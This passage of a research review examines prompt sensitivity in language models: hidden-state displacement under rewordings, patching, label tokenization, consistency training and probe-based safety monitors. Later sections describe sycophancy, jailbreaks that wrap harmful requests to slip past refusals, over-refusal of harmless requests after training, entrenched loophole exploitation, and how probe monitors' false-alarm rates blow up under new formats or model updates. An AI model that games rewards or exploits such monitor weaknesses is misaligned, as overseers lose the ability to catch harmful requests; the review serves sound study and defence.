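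Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the displacement in 11 models of up to 4 billion parameters, combining 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama 3.2 3B, on ARC-Challenge, the gradient shrank from early to late layers while the displacement grew from almost 0 to about 70, and the bound rose overall. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together through the first three of four stages. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them, and that this explains prompt sensitivity.

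A high upper bound allows for a large change in log-probability but doesn't show that one occurs. The straight-line approximation may also fail over a distance as large as 70. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar approximation halfway through Qwen3-32B to predict which rewritten questions the model would get wrong, with an AUC of 0.683. The model's margin on the original question, which is its score for the correct option minus its score for the best wrong one, was a better predictor, with an AUC of 0.869, even though it includes no information about the rewriting. Near the output, at layer 54 of 64, a gradient estimate was much more accurate. Its average error in estimating the effect of replacing one state was 0.18, compared with an average effect of 0.90.

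The comparison with the image classifier is weak too. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. A distance of 70 is impossible on that scale, so they did not scale Llama's states in the same way. Vectors in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer, and distances grow with them. A distance of 70 between two states means an angle of 41° if each has a length of 100, but only 8° if each has a length of 500.

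Some of the displacement is also to be expected, because the templates call for different next tokens. Several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", while others stop right after the last option. The next token should be a letter after "Answer:", but it could well be a line break after the text of an option, so the internal states used for these predictions ought to differ. Showing that a model fails to cluster equivalent prompts would also require comparing the distances between those prompts with the distances between different questions. Wu and colleagues used unrelated pairs as a baseline in this way and found that translations were most alike in the middle layers.

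Liu and Chu can answer the objection that they found only a loose bound by pointing to a patching experiment. They patched one prompt's state at a given layer into a run on an equivalent prompt, which set the displacement at that layer to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B, on ARC-Challenge, the average difference between the two prompts' log-probabilities fell from 2.49 nats to 1.66 when they patched a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three-quarters. The difference fell in every model they tested.

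So the states carry part of the difference. But copying a state removes both the size and the direction of the displacement, so the experiment can't show that the size is responsible. Copying at a later layer would also help whatever the cause, because attention then has fewer layers left in which to bring the difference back from other positions. Liu and Chu also report that, within a model family, models with a higher average bound answer less consistently, but they tested only two or three models per family. None of their models has more than 4 billion parameters, and several, such as GPT-2, are old.

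### When a displacement flips an answer

Hu and colleagues separated size from direction in larger models. They took 500 MMLU questions and rewrote each in six ways, with changes such as irrelevant additions or altered sentence structure. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but it answered 8.1% of the rewrites of those questions incorrectly. For Gemma 4 31B, the figure was 7.2%.

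The score used to predict the failures combined the margin on the original question with two measurements of the model's state at the prompt's last token. In Qwen, these were the displacement at layer 52 and the gain, the factor by which the displacement grew by layer 54. If the states for the original and the rewrite are 20 apart at layer 52 and 30 apart at layer 54, the gain is 1.5. The combined score had an AUC of 0.953, even on questions and kinds of rewriting that were not used to fit it. In Gemma, a score built the same way from earlier layers had an AUC of 0.910, compared with 0.787 for the margin alone.

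These figures are somewhat inflated, because Hu and colleagues chose the layers using the same questions. When they applied Qwen's score unchanged to rewrites from ReClor, a test of logical reading, its AUC was 0.926, lower than the 0.956 for the margin alone, though there were only 15 failures. Some of the rewrites may also have changed the task. In an AI-assisted check of a sample, three of the six kinds of rewriting failed a strict test of whether they preserved the task. Leaving those three out of the sample barely changed the AUC, though only 19 failures remained.

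Rewrites that fail tend to change the model's internal state more. When one rewrite of a question failed and another did not, the failing one had the larger displacement in 68% of pairs and the larger gain in 78%. But the direction of the change also matters a lot, even when its size is held equal. Hu and colleagues took 72 failing rewrites and moved the state at layer 54 halfway back to the state for the original question, which repaired 51% of the answers. Steps of the same length in random directions repaired 3%.

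Between layers 52 and 54, the displacement changes partly along its existing direction and partly at right angles to it. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues replaced only the direction of the right-angled part with one from a harmless rewrite of the same question, keeping the displacement's size and gain the same. This corrected 33 of 44 failing answers. Random directions corrected about 39%, so some of the benefit probably came just from removing the harmful direction. Giving harmless rewrites a direction from a failing one made 34% of the answers wrong, compared with about 1% for random directions.

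Liu and Chu's bound leaves out the cosine, but in these experiments the cosine often determines whether the answer changes. A long displacement can leave the answer unchanged, as in case A of the toy model.

### Option labels and their tokens

In multiple-choice questions, problems can start in the tokenizer. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that take both images and text. They combined four sets of labels (such as capital letters or Roman numerals), four ways of setting off a label (such as "A." or "(A)") and three ways of separating the options, making 48 formats. They also rotated the options so that a preference for one position couldn't explain the results. On one dataset, LLaVA-OV's accuracy differed by nearly 50 percentage points between two of the formats.

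Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")". The model has to answer "A", but the token for a bare "A" then doesn't appear in the options. The table compares formats where this happens with formats that keep the label separate, and gives the cosine similarity between the input embeddings of the merged token and the bare label.

| Model | Similarity of merged and bare label | Change in accuracy (%) |
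|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.03 | −43.4 |
| LLaVA-OV | 0.27 | −30.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.26 | −18.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.01 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.24 | +0.9 |
| Phi-4 | 0.61 | +4.2 |

The seventh model, Gemma-3, has a tokenizer that never merged the labels, and its accuracy varied least across the formats. Rosenthal and colleagues think the other models lose accuracy when the merged token's vector is too unlike the bare label's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two vectors are almost equally similar in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, and only Qwen2-VL loses accuracy.

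Merging also coincides with particular formats, so the brackets themselves may cause part of the loss in accuracy. A cleaner test would keep the text "(A)" but force the tokenizer to split it into "(", "A" and ")". If accuracy recovered, the merged token would be the cause. Kaplan et al. and Jain et al. already control token splits this way for other purposes.

Even when every label has its own token, models answer more accurately with some sets of labels than with others. Rosenthal and colleagues identified attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention step) that seem to copy a label into the answer. For these heads, they measured the gap in attention between the label that received the most and the one that received the second most. On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about images, both this gap and accuracy were higher for letters than for numbers or Roman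 numerals. The correlation between the two was 0.93, but across only four sets of labels.

Familiarity with letters may not be the reason, since the names of Greek letters worked about as well in two of the models. It is also unclear whether decisive attention produces correct answers, or whether a model that has already worked out the answer attends to its label more decisively. The main experiments only observed attention, and altering it would help to settle this.

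### An irrelevant number in a physics problem

An irrelevant detail can also interfere later in the model's processing, even when its tokens are intact. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) studies this with DECOY, a benchmark of 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in a single detail. In one family, an object with a mass of 2 kg moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory whose floor area is 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The floor area doesn't affect the object's kinetic energy, which is 36 J in every version.

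Earlier studies relied on people or other models to check that a rewording kept the meaning. DECOY uses a stronger check, in which a computer algebra program solves the governing equation for the answer and confirms that the irrelevant quantity doesn't appear in the solution. In 15 of the families, the irrelevant detail is instead a change of units, such as 200 W to 0.2 kW, and the program confirms that the conversion is exact.

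For each family, Mishra and colleagues recorded the log-probability of the correct answer in all four versions and calculated the largest drop from the first version:

S = largest of (log p in first version − log p in another version)

They called a family sensitive if S was at least 0.5 nats, meaning the probability fell by a factor of 1.65 or more. They fixed this threshold before training any probes. Of 140 families, 50.0% were sensitive in Qwen2.5-7B and 22.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 25 were sensitive in both. In Qwen, the rate was 34% when the detail was an unrelated quantity such as a temperature, and 53% when it was in the same units as the answer. All five families with a change of units were sensitive.

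A family can count as sensitive even if the answer never changed. In the floor-area family, Qwen answered 36 J every time, although the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats. One of the largest drops, 10.03 nats, came from a problem whose answer is a torque of 6.928 N·m and which mentions a separate torque of 6.9 N·m. Qwen got all four versions wrong. Even in the first version, it assigned a probability below 10⁻¹⁹ to the exact string that the researchers scored, "6.928 N*m", while Qwen wrote its units as "N.m". Hua and colleagues' objection to scoring by probability applies here, since when a probability is already that low, a tenfold or ten-thousandfold fall has no practical effect on what the model writes.

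The 50% figure also depends on taking the largest of three drops. If a model's log-probability varied randomly from one version to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and no systematic pull, about 45% of families would count as sensitive. That variation would still be a fault, because an ideal solver would show none, but the 50% figure alone is not evidence that irrelevant numbers systematically pull the model toward them.

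Near matches provide better evidence for attraction. In a problem whose answer is 18 N, Qwen's log-probability dropped by 2.30 nats when the irrelevant temperature of a wall was 18 °C, the largest drop in the family. The units differ, so the model seems to react to the numeral. Across 100 families, however, the correlation between the closeness of the two numbers and the size of the drop was only 0.07. If there is an effect, it is mostly limited to numbers that nearly match.

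### Predicting and removing the sensitivity

Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe to predict from the states at the end of the prompt whether a family would be sensitive. At layer 18 of Qwen's 28, the probe had an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. A much simpler signal, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities (how evenly they are spread), reached 0.727 after the researchers fitted it to the same labels. The 95% interval for the difference between the probe and entropy runs from −0.074 to 0.141, so 135 families are too few to tell which predicts better.

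The sensitivity probe may partly detect how difficult a problem is. A probe trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly did just as well at predicting sensitivity, with an AUC of 0.766. After removing the part of the sensitivity probe's score that this second probe could explain, the AUC was 0.738. There is little sign that the sensitivity probe detects near matches, since some of its most confident mistakes were on problems that resembled sensitive ones but had no number close to the answer. Its AUC on whole areas of physics left out of its training data was 0.750, but the same test with shuffled labels averaged 0.734, so the result doesn't establish that the probe generalises.

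To look for a cause, the researchers switched off four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen on 20 strongly sensitive families. They measured recovery, the reduction in S divided by its original value, so 1 means the drop has disappeared. Recovery averaged 1.87, compared with 0.02 for random changes of the same size to the layer's states. Accuracy on 40 other families changed little, from 70.0% to 71.3%. Switching off head 11 alone gave a recovery of 1.85, almost the whole effect.

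This is good evidence that the head contributes to the sensitivity in these problems, but it is less clear that removing the head restores sound behaviour, because a recovery of 1.87 overshoots. If S starts at 2 nats, that recovery takes it to −1.74, so the correct answer becomes at least 1.74 nats more probable in each of the other versions than in the first. An ideal solver would give the correct answer the same probability in all four versions. When Mishra and colleagues counted every recovery above 1 as exactly 1, the average was 0.97, which describes how often the drop disappeared but leaves out the overshoot.

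The finding doesn't extend far beyond those 20 families. Switching off the same heads worked in five families with an unrelated quantity, but recovery was below 0.35 in four of five families with a change of units. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama, where the interval ran from −3.5 to 6.7, or in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where recovery was 0.09.

### One judgement, two output formats

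The format of the answer can make a difference even later in the computation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) studies models that grade text. In one example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't flatly contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but both are odd for descriptions of the same scene.

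Feldhus and colleagues searched five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, for the connections that carry such a judgement. They ran pairs of prompts that deserved different ratings and, for every connection, multiplied the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component. They used this approximation, which also appears in Liu and Chu's derivation, to make a shortlist of connections, then checked the shortlist by patching. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating.

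Next, they traced the connections for a yes/no version of each task. Some components, which they call the Latent Evaluator, mattered for both formats. Others, mostly in late layers, mattered for only one. In their account, the evaluator produces one stable judgement, and the late, format-specific branches distort it on the way to the output.

The main test copied the evaluator's states from a prompt that deserved five stars into a yes/no prompt that the model would normally answer "No". If the evaluator carries a judgement that both formats share, the answer should become positive. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer became positive for at least 99% of pairs on three tasks: logical entailment, sentence similarity and comparing the quality of replies. The model always gave this answer as "Yes", never as "5".

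But in the other four models, the answer changed for fewer than half of the pairs in 16 of the 19 combinations tested. For Gemma-3-27B, it changed for 96.8% of pairs on sentence similarity but only 0.7% on entailment. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to output branches that don't respond to the copied states, especially when there are three possible labels instead of two. They acknowledge that the evaluator's states may instead be specific to a format in those cases, but think other tests support the first explanation. In one of these tests, steering the models along a single direction changed the output in cases where copying the whole pattern did not.

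The account therefore fits Qwen2.5-7B well and is plausible but unproven for the other models. Even when both circuits contain the same components, those components may hold different information, because a component can behave differently when the format changes. A more direct test would use items on which the two formats disagree, such as the one about the boy and the lake. If the evaluator's reading stayed the same while the verdict changed, the fault would have to lie later in the model.

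### What patching can and cannot establish

A patch shows that the state it changes can affect a particular output in a particular context. Any further conclusion depends on the comparison. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) used patching to study system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, in 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured how much a system prompt changed the arrangement of the hidden states relative to one another. They then replaced the states at five layers with those from a run without the system prompt.

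On ten coding questions, replacing the states in the five most-changed layers usually affected the proportion of output lines that looked like code more than replacing those in the five least-changed layers. The difference exceeded a small preset margin in 16 of the 17 models. But this is roughly what one should expect, since replacing a state with a nearly identical one can't do much. A better comparison would be to alter the states randomly by a matching amount, as Hu and colleagues did.

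System prompts carry instructions that should change the output, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes that preserve meaning. But it is another case where the size of a change is a poor guide to its content. Instructions that imposed restrictions and one that said there were none produced almost identical profiles across the layers, with an average correlation of 0.997. In the 14 smaller models, a probe could identify the type of system prompt with at least 85% accuracy at every layer, including layers whose arrangement hardly changed.

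Patching experiments also need to control for depth, because a change made close to the output has fewer layers in which to fade. In the 72 failing cases from Qwen3-32B, Hu and colleagues moved the state towards the original by the same absolute distance at six layers. The margin improved by 0.02 at layer 40, 0.47 at layer 54 and 0.42 at layer 56. Closeness to the output may explain some of the rise, but it can't explain the peak at layer 54, since the improvement was smaller at layer 56.

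Even a well-controlled patch only approximates the change of wording it imitates, because rewriting a prompt alters the states at many positions, whereas most patches alter one. On 601 rewrites of ReClor questions, changing the entire prompt moved Qwen's margin by 1.15 on average. Copying only the last token's state at layer 54 moved it by 0.90, and for a given rewrite the two effects differed by 0.39 on average. When Hu and colleagues copied the state at layer 52 instead, the resulting change at layer 54 differed from the change produced by the full rewrite by about 48% of the latter's size, because attention in the two layers between had brought in information from positions the patch did not change.

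A patch can also bring the states closer together without helping the answer. Hu and colleagues restored the original output of a single attention or MLP step in layer 53 or 54. This reduced the later displacement by about 10% but had no clear average effect on the margin. Most of those rewrites had not caused an error. The researchers then narrowed the test to failing rewrites and the attention step of layer 54, and fixed the procedure before trying it on 250 new questions. It repaired 13 of 27 failures, while 108 random changes repaired none. This result applies to failures they had already identified, and each repair used the state from the original wording, so someone with only the faulty prompt could not carry it out.

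Finally, they repeated the experiment with the answer options in four different orders. Thirty-two rewrites caused a failure in at least one order, but 28 of them did so in only one, and none did so in all four. For most of these rewrites, then, the error depended on both the new wording and the order of the options. Recalculating the repair for each order fixed 16 of 37 failures. Directions borrowed from other questions with the same correct letter worked in only 10 of 148 attempts, so the repair wasn't merely pushing the model towards that letter.

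## Training models to treat rewordings alike

Developers can train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a prompt, rather than repairing the answer after a rewording has changed it. Ordinary training already does this to some extent. For example, it made OLMo-2-7B less sensitive to unusual token splits. Other methods train for consistency directly, by varying the training text or by rewarding matching outputs or hidden states.

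### Facts learned in one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how much the wording of training text can matter. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half.

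When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models memorised the text but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, with 33% correct. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and shuffled sentences, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Varying the wording alone raised accuracy to 41%, and shuffling the same sentences five times raised it to 70%, so the order of the facts mattered as well as the wording.

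Probes of the model's hidden states suggest why varied biographies improved its answers. In a model trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the person's employer only about 2% of the time, close to chance, until the position just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the sentences before it, which a question doesn't contain. In a model trained on five varied biographies per person, probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, because the model had linked the facts to the person's name.

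Training data doesn't need five versions of every fact. For people with only one biography, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 86.8% when the training data also included varied biographies of 100,000 other people. Mixing questions into the original training gave similar accuracy, 86.6%, with single biographies. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses an adapted version of the same data, also treats varied text as crucial for learning facts instead of memorising sentences. Ordinary models learn from web text that states famous facts in many ways, so this problem is more likely to affect obscure facts.

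### Matching outputs or hidden states

Consistency training starts with a trained model and a pair of prompts. The clean prompt asks a question, and the wrapped prompt adds text that shouldn't affect the answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The model's own response to the clean prompt is the training target for the wrapped prompt, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced a version that matches outputs. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared it with a version that matches hidden states. The two methods minimise different losses:

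output loss = −log p(y | wrapped prompt)

activation loss = average of ‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

In the output loss, y is the original model's response to the clean prompt. The loss is low when the model being trained is likely to give that same response to the wrapped prompt. In the activation loss, h is a hidden state in the model being trained and h₀ is the matching state in a frozen copy of the original. This loss averages the squared distance between the two states over every layer, but only over the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions made the model behave erratically.

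Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's wrong answer, and on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's refusals.

| Test | Model | Before | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisted the user's wrong answer | Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Resisted the user's wrong answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
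| Complied with jailbreaks (ClearHarm) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Answered harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Output matching was far better at stopping jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. The jailbreak tests mixed familiar and unfamiliar kinds of wrapping, so their results don't show how well either method handles unfamiliar ones.

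In Gemma 3 4B, the activation distance rose during output matching, although one might expect the training to bring the hidden states for the clean and wrapped prompts closer together. If this distance is the activation loss, the rise doesn't show that the two prompts' states moved apart, because the loss compares the trained model with the original one. Training could have shifted the states for both prompts together. A direct test would compare the two prompts' states within the trained model, then check whether a truth probe transfers between them. Irpan and colleagues did neither, so the evidence that output matching works comes only from the models' answers.

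### New cues and new phrasings

Chua and colleagues tested whether training a model to ignore one cue makes it less sensitive to others. They trained GPT-3.5 to ignore a user's suggested answer, using many paraphrases of the suggestion. The effect of that cue fell by 86% on new question sets, and the effect of eight other cues fell by an average of 37%. With only one wording of the suggestion, the average reduction was 20%. Training on clean prompts and the model's own responses to them reduced the average by only 12%, so most of the improvement came from pairing those responses with prompts that contained the suggestion. Sensitivity to the order of two options barely changed, perhaps because there was no added text to ignore.

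Training a model to ignore one cue doesn't always make it less sensitive to others. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, trained two models to ignore an argument for a wrong answer. Output matching reduced the average effect of five other cues in Llama 3.1 8B, but not in OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B. It also made both models less likely to mention a cue that had swayed their answer. The target response never mentions the cue, so the training discourages mentioning it even if the model still relies on it.

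Their alternative matches only how often the model follows the cue. It samples many responses to each prompt and gives each response to the wrapped prompt a reward:

reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

Here p is the share of responses that choose the suggested answer when the cue is present, and p₀ is the share when it is absent. T is 1 if the response chooses that answer and 0 otherwise. If p is 0.40 and p₀ is 0.05, a response that chooses the suggested answer gets −0.21 and any other response gets 0.14, whether or not it mentions the cue. This method reduced the average effect of the other cues in both models without making them mention those cues less. It needed only 64 questions, compared with at least 2,000 for output matching, but sampled 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 responses in all.

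*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) compared all three approaches for rephrased instructions on four models. Fine-tuning on several phrasings of each task gave the highest accuracy but didn't reliably make answers to individual questions more stable. Adding a loss to align either outputs or hidden states didn't reliably stabilize them either, and Sadrieh found that the gains from these losses did not transfer from the training data to the test data.

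Sadrieh attributes part of the problem to conflicts between phrasings. During training, each phrasing calls for a slightly different change to the model's weights, and for 57% of the weights, at least two phrasings called for changes in opposite directions. Suppose three phrasings call for changes of 3, 1 and −1 to one weight. Ordinary training averages them to 1. One of Sadrieh's methods discards the −1, because most of the changes are positive, and averages the other two to get 2. When Sadrieh trained all the weights, methods of this kind nearly halved the variation between phrasings on individual questions, with little loss of accuracy.

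Consistency training can also spread a fault, because it copies whatever the model does on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In models trained to be sycophantic, activation matching raised the sycophancy rate by an average of 18.8 percentage points. Output matching raised it by 10.0 points, but less consistently. But both methods sharply reduced the exploitation of loopholes in tasks. Irpan and colleagues avoided the danger of spreading a fault in their jailbreak training by keeping only prompts to which the model had originally responded safely.

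### Testing a belief through its neighbours

A model can answer a question the same way every time and still change its answer under slight pressure. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

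They propose testing a belief through related questions as well. For a question about who was vice-president of a mathematical union, these might cover the rest of that person's career. The score is

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the rates for the m related questions. A model that always gets the main question right, but gets three related ones right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, scores 0.6. As written, the formula gives zero if the model always misses even one related question, which seems harsh when the related facts are obscure.

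The score helps predict which answers will stay correct. Among facts that Qwen2.5-32B had answered with perfect consistency, misleading peers reduced accuracy by 16.0% for the roughly one-third with the highest scores and by 25.7% for those with the lowest.

Structure-Aware Training is meant to make newly learned facts more robust. Xu and colleagues first took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong and taught them to the model using paraphrased questions and answers. They then froze one copy as a teacher and trained another to give the same answers when the question followed related or irrelevant text. The loss was the KL divergence between the two models' answer probabilities, which is zero when those probabilities are identical.

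Both copies knew the facts about equally well, with 92.4% accuracy without this extra step and 93.0% with it. But under misleading context, average accuracy was 30.9% without the step and 60.6% with it. The paper describes this gain of about 30 percentage points as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%. Training on paraphrases had therefore taught the model the facts, but it still often answered wrongly when the context was misleading. The gain from the extra step extended to a kind of misleading context not used in training, though the test covered 100 facts in one model and measured only answers. The step also lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.9% to 80.1%.

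### Safety training where meaning outweighs language

*LASA* makes use of a similarity between hidden states that the model already has. Safety training in a few languages often fails in others, even when the model understands the request. To find where the model represents the request's meaning, the researchers choose the layer with the largest difference between its two silhouette scores:

silhouette by meaning − silhouette by language

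The formula selected layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and a layer between 45% and 68% of the way through each Qwen model. It would select a layer even if representations grouped mainly by language at every layer, but translations of the same request did cluster together in Llama's middle layers.

At the chosen layer, they trained a small network to classify requests as harmful or harmless, then trained the whole model to respond using both the prompt and the classifier's score. They trained on data in English, Chinese and Korean, and tested on those and seven other languages. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over two benchmarks. "Ordinary training" uses the same kind of loss (KTO, which learns from responses marked as desirable or undesirable) without the classifier.

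| Model | Test | Before | Ordinary training | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten languages | 24.7% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 52.0% | 22.0% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten languages | 18.8% | 10.7% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Swahili | 71.0% | 65.0% | 19.0% |

Ordinary training achieved most of the average improvement in Llama, but LASA was much better in Swahili, which neither method had seen in training. LASA did worse than ordinary training when its classifier was at Llama's last layer, with 8.0% of harmful requests succeeding. These results support the claim that the middle layers carry information about harm across languages, but they don't show that training made the states themselves more alike.

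Other changes to a request's form were harder to defend against. When hard-to-interpret emoji replaced words, 11% of harmful requests succeeded against LASA, compared with 15% against ordinary training and 4% against another standard method. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same or improved, but those benchmarks don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and such refusals were the main drawback of output matching.

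### Too much invariance

All of these methods depend on someone deciding which differences the model should ignore, and the size of an edit is a poor guide. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) shows how changing one word, from "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats" to "Describe the sleeping behavior of domestic cats", changes the correct response. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to paraphrase each question and check that they would still choose the same option. If the paraphrase changes the question's meaning, this check could teach the model to give the same answer to two different questions.

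Models already ignore some changes that matter. In one condition of *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), models passed 85% of tests on average as the researchers deleted more and more of the prompt. But when a single swap, such as "max" to "min", reversed the task, the models adapted only 54% of the time. Training that rewards only consistency could make models more likely to ignore such changes. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to respond consistently to paraphrases, but accepts that models should often adapt to what they infer about a user.

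A fair test would therefore include both edits that should change the answer and edits that shouldn't, much as decorrelated training does for probes. The tests of Structure-Aware Training included no edits that should change the answer. All the added context was false or irrelevant, so a model that ignored everything before the question would have done very well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could also make a model keep a false belief when the context corrects it.

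## What the fragility means for deployed models and their monitors

Rewording a statement changes the hidden states of small open models and makes truth probes less accurate. To conclude that deployed models' answers are also unreliable, we would have to assume that researchers' edits resemble what users type, that small open models resemble deployed ones, and that a model's answers get worse when a probe becomes less accurate.

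Rewording can change a deployed model's answers, as Romanou and colleagues measured directly in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It is still unclear whether fragile hidden states are a further reason to expect failures.

### What users type

Many tests, such as Romanou and colleagues' typo test, damage the text more than ordinary typing would, and Yu and colleagues designed their paraphrases to cause errors. A developer can use such tests to find possible failures, but not to estimate how often those failures will happen.

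Undamaged text can also differ from a researcher's data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to detect prompts that try to get past a model's safety training. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. At those cut-offs, the probes flagged 12% to 20% of the harmless prompts in one collection from real chatbot users and 15% to 26% in another. The probes' training data also included Dolly prompts as harmless examples, so the probes may have learned to treat that style as safe.

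Setting the cut-offs on real users' prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5% or less, but the probes then caught only 40–71% of harmful prompts on average, down from 77–95%. Real inputs can therefore make probes less reliable even without typos, and tests that change one feature at a time may miss this.

### Small open models and deployed ones

How well small models represent deployed ones depends on the kind of change to the input. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 lost nearly as much accuracy as the open models when words were damaged, but far less than Llama 3.1 8B when the layout around the prompt changed.

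Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested whether different models arrange information in similar ways. A probe can't normally move between models, because their hidden states have different sizes and directions. They therefore described each input by its angles to a fixed set of 300 or 600 other examples, called anchors:

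angle = arccos(u · v / (length of u × length of v))

Here u is the input's states from every layer, concatenated, and v is the same for an anchor. If an input is at 40° and 75° from two anchors in one model, and at 42° and 71° in another, a probe trained on these angles will score it similarly in both.

On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' advantage over chance. A probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the larger model. But transferred probes that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem did little better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.524. A new probe trained on that model reached 0.785.

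These results give some reason to expect that findings from small models will carry over. But all the models were open, and models that arrange information similarly can still differ in how sensitive they are to wording. Haller and colleagues' results also give conflicting predictions for larger models, because the largest Llama model had the least robust probe readings but generally more robust judgements than the smaller ones.

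### Probe readings and answers

The assumption that answers get worse when probe readings do has the least support. The results for the largest Llama model count against it, and Nayan and colleagues found the reverse mismatch in Gemma 2 9B, where the answers got worse but the probe readings did not.

A probe can also give the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models lists of eight pairs, each matching a noun with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. Fourteen of the models made enough mistakes to study. On the questions they got wrong, a probe on the model's internal state at the end of the prompt identified the correct action about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed actions. Changing only the noun in the question generally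 changed the probe's answer to match, so the probe wasn't just detecting which words were in the list.

They then steered eight models towards the probe's reading whenever it disagreed with the model's answer. Accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points on average, so the directions they used affect the answer in this task. The gain ranged from 43 points in Pythia-1.4B to less than one in Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89% of the time.

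A drop in a probe's accuracy is therefore a good reason to test the model's answers on the same inputs, but it can't replace that test.

### False alarms

A monitor built on a probe fails when the probe fails, even if the model's answers are perfect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and a monitor catches 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 harmless requests, so about 9% of its alarms are correct:

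share of correct alarms = 95 / (95 + 1,000)

If an unfamiliar format raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, the monitor flags about 10,000 harmless requests, and only about 1% of its alarms are correct. It still flags the same 95 harmful requests, but if its operators can check only 1,100 alarms, chosen at random, they will see about 10 of those 95.

Increases of this size occur, at least when developers update a model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set the cut-offs to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced each model with a related version, such as a later release, without changing the probe, the cut-off or the prompts. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the AUC never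 changed by more than 0.0058, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A new format could shift the scores in the same way.

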